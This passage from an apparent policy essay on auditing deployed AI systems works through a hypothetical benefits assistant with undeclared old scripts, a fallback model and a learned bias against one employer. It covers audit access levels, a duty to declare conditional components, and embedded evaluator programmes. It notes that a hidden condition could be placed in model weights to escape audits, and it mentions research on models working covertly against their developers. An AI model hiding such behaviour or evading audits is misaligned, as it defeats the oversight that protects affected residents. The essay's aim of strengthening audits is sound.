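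Even AAL-1 would improve on ordinary black-box testing by letting the auditor switch off the classifiers that block certain inputs and outputs. The auditor could then tell whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter. AAL-2 would add a check that the audited model is the one the company has deployed. Auditors at that level could detect negligence, so AAL-2 is reasonably suited to finding forgotten components, provided the auditors look in the right place. If a company has 50 internal services and the auditor reviews ten at random, she has a 20 per cent chance of reviewing the one that contains an old script. It would be better to use a program to search the code of all 50.

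Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may examine a company's best-known system and miss a riskier one, or test a configuration other than the one in use. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company. To catch omissions, they suggest measures such as random checks of logs, comparisons between public and private documents, and protected channels for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

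The paper has 48 named authors, not all of whom endorse every claim. Some work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and two work for the AI Underwriting Company. These organisations could gain work or influence if audits became standard.

### A duty to declare

Access lets an auditor look for hidden components, but she still has to work out which parts nobody recorded. A duty to declare would require the provider to list them. A version modelled on US car emissions rules would cover every function that changes the system's behaviour under some condition and every old component the provider has kept. Failing to declare a component would be a breach regardless of what the component does.

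A breach would be easy to prove, as with undeclared devices in cars. An authority would only need to find the benefits assistant's second old script and check whether it was on the list. It would not have to show that the script's flag had ever been on or that any resident had received a wrong answer.

The duty would also give the provider a reason to search its own system, because omissions would carry a penalty. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that documentation in general places more responsibility on developers, especially when the law penalises omissions. The list would also help auditors, because finding one omission would suggest that there might be others.

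The list could become too long to use, because ordinary software contains huge numbers of conditions. Uber alone had roughly 8,100 feature flags. The duty would need a threshold. It could cover anything that can change which model, prompt, rule, tool or filter determines an answer, and exclude conditions that only change details such as the colour of a button. Programs can produce much of the list from the code and settings.

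Learned behaviours are a harder problem because a language model changes its answer in response to almost any change in the question, and nobody can list all the conditions it has learned. A strict duty to disclose them would put every provider in breach on the day of release. But exempting them altogether would give a dishonest provider a reason to put a hidden condition in the weights, where it would be harder to find and lawful to omit.

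A workable rule would probably treat engineered components and learned behaviours differently. Providers would be strictly responsible for listing the components their engineers built, bought or kept. For learned behaviours, they would have to declare the ones they knew about, the data they trained on, the searches they ran and the results. A provider would be in breach if it withheld a known behaviour or skipped a required search, but not if its searches missed a behaviour. This follows Seth and Sankarapu's distinction between claims that tests can settle and claims of absence.

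Under this rule, the benefits provider would be in breach for omitting both old scripts and the older model. It would be in breach over the employer behaviour only if someone at the provider knew about it or the provider skipped a search. Proving what the provider knew could be difficult, and would depend on internal messages, test reports and staff willing to talk.

Strict responsibility may seem harsh on a small firm that overlooked a script, so the law could waive the penalty for providers that promptly report their own omissions. It could also keep the full list confidential, since a public inventory of rarely used functions would help attackers. The Volkswagen case showed that a disclosure duty works only alongside inspections.

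### What AI companies have allowed so far

According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, President Trump presented a voluntary accord that encourages AI companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could meet that wording with an evaluator who tests its models' capabilities but never sees its serving code.

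On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors.

The table compares the terms of METR's access at Anthropic with those of Apollo's at OpenAI, which differ considerably. Its sources are Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

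| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model versions relevant to agreed claims |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
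| Staff | May share information as they would with a colleague, outside those limits | Only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo may publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. Apollo has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. These terms help readers judge a report even when they cannot see the evidence.

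Few other evaluators have comparable access. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

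ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other assignments. Apollo will study whether models work covertly against their developers, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. None of these assignments involves searching a deployed product for old or unrecorded parts. METR has broader access at Anthropic and might find such parts there. But without customer data, it cannot check a sample of the answers real users receive, which is the hardest test for a system to evade.

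Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that their access is less than Altman pledged.

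Interviews with staff are especially important for legacy components, because an engineer may remember an undocumented workaround. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, and such fear would reduce what an auditor could learn from interviews.

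### Stolen weights and trade secrets

Developers worry that an auditor could leak a model's weights, which would let others run the model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce this risk. An auditor can run her tests through an interface that returns the results without letting her copy the weights. She can also develop her tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. For unrestricted access, she can work on the developer's premises, as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency do at nuclear sites.

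The paper adds that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to recruit them. The comparison is fair, but each extra person with access still adds risk. Sealed environments could reduce that risk further. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one, though Brundage and colleagues note that the trial used only small systems not in commercial use.

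The objection hardly applies to the benefits assistant's old scripts and routing rule, which an auditor can find without the weights.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because the auditor has to understand them to do the audit. Companies already show confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers, often through "clean teams" whose members take no part in decisions where the information could create a conflict. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It also reports that disputes arise because the same detail can be valuable intellectual property and relevant to a risk. It would help to agree on narrow categories of redaction in advance and to have an independent mediator, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for disputes over access.

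### Cost and the supply of auditors

An AAL-1 audit at $300,000 or more would be a small expense for a frontier developer but could exceed the value of a county's contract for a benefits assistant. But that estimate is for general-purpose models with a wide range of dangerous abilities, and searching one product's code and settings should cost much less. Companies that build on the same commercial model could also share the findings of a single independent inspection of its weights, which is the expensive part. Each company would still have to examine its own fine-tuning, adapters and code.

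People who can inspect weights are scarce. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. METR now has assignments at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two leading developers depend partly on the same small organisation. Seth and Sankarapu say that the main evaluators are largely American and British, although the laws they would help enforce come from many countries.

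Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors and the use of teams in which a lead auditor hires specialists. The shortage of qualified auditors should be less severe for legacy components than for learned behaviours. Tracing old code, reading settings and comparing servers are ordinary software work, and far more people can do that than can interpret a model's internal activity.

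### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and CNBC reports that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI's arrangements include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods.

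These rules deal with personal conflicts but still let the company choose its auditor. A company that dislikes one auditor's approach can hire another next year. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the terms of engagement to discourage this. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. They also want a public body to supervise the auditors, as the United States has for financial auditing.

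The benefits office has a simpler option because it is the customer. It can hire the auditor itself and write the access she needs into its contract with the provider. Few members of the public have that bargaining power with the providers of the chatbots they use.

### Changes after the audit

Code and settings can change soon after an audit, so Brundage and colleagues would check the parts that change faster more often. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, and would examine major releases and incidents when they occur. Automatic monitoring would cover fast-changing settings. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when those conditions were no longer met.

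For the benefits assistant, the auditor could attach a list of approved hashes and settings to her report. A program would compare the running system with the list every hour and alert the auditor and the office to any difference. A corrected spelling mistake would need no further work, but a new model would need a fresh audit. These hourly checks protect the conclusions about code and settings fairly well. If an outside supplier runs the main model, the program cannot read its hash, so the office would have to rely on the supplier's notices and on statistical comparisons of the answers.

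### An audit of the benefits assistant

Suppose the office's contract gives the auditor the source code, the live settings and a test copy of the whole system, and lets her examine the weights on the provider's premises. It would make sense for her to start with the code and logs, because they are easy to search and should lead her to three of the four missing parts. She would spend most of her time on the employer behaviour.

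| Part | Material to hand over | Inspection to run | Likely finding | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Old script that nothing can call | Source code, history of changes, and file hashes from every server | Trace everything the program can call, and compare the servers | An unused script with outdated income limits | The program might find and call the script by name while running |
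| B. Old script behind a flag that is off | Source code, live settings, and the flag's history | Find every place that reads the flag, then switch it on in the test copy | Answers that use the old limits whenever the flag is on | Someone may turn the flag on after the audit, or may have done so before the surviving records begin |
| C. Older model that answers under heavy load | Routing rules, both models, logs that name the model, and cloud bills | Overload the test copy, compare the logs with the bills, and test the older model separately | A second model that answers some residents and makes more mistakes | The older model may have learned behaviours of its own |
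| D. Learned behaviour tied to one employer | Main model's weights, a reference model, old case files, and a sample of residents' questions | Repeat one eligible case with each local employer's name, compare outcomes in the files, and inspect the weights | A wrong "probably not" for one employer, and perhaps the files that taught it | The model may respond to other conditions that nobody thought to test, and its origin may stay unclear |
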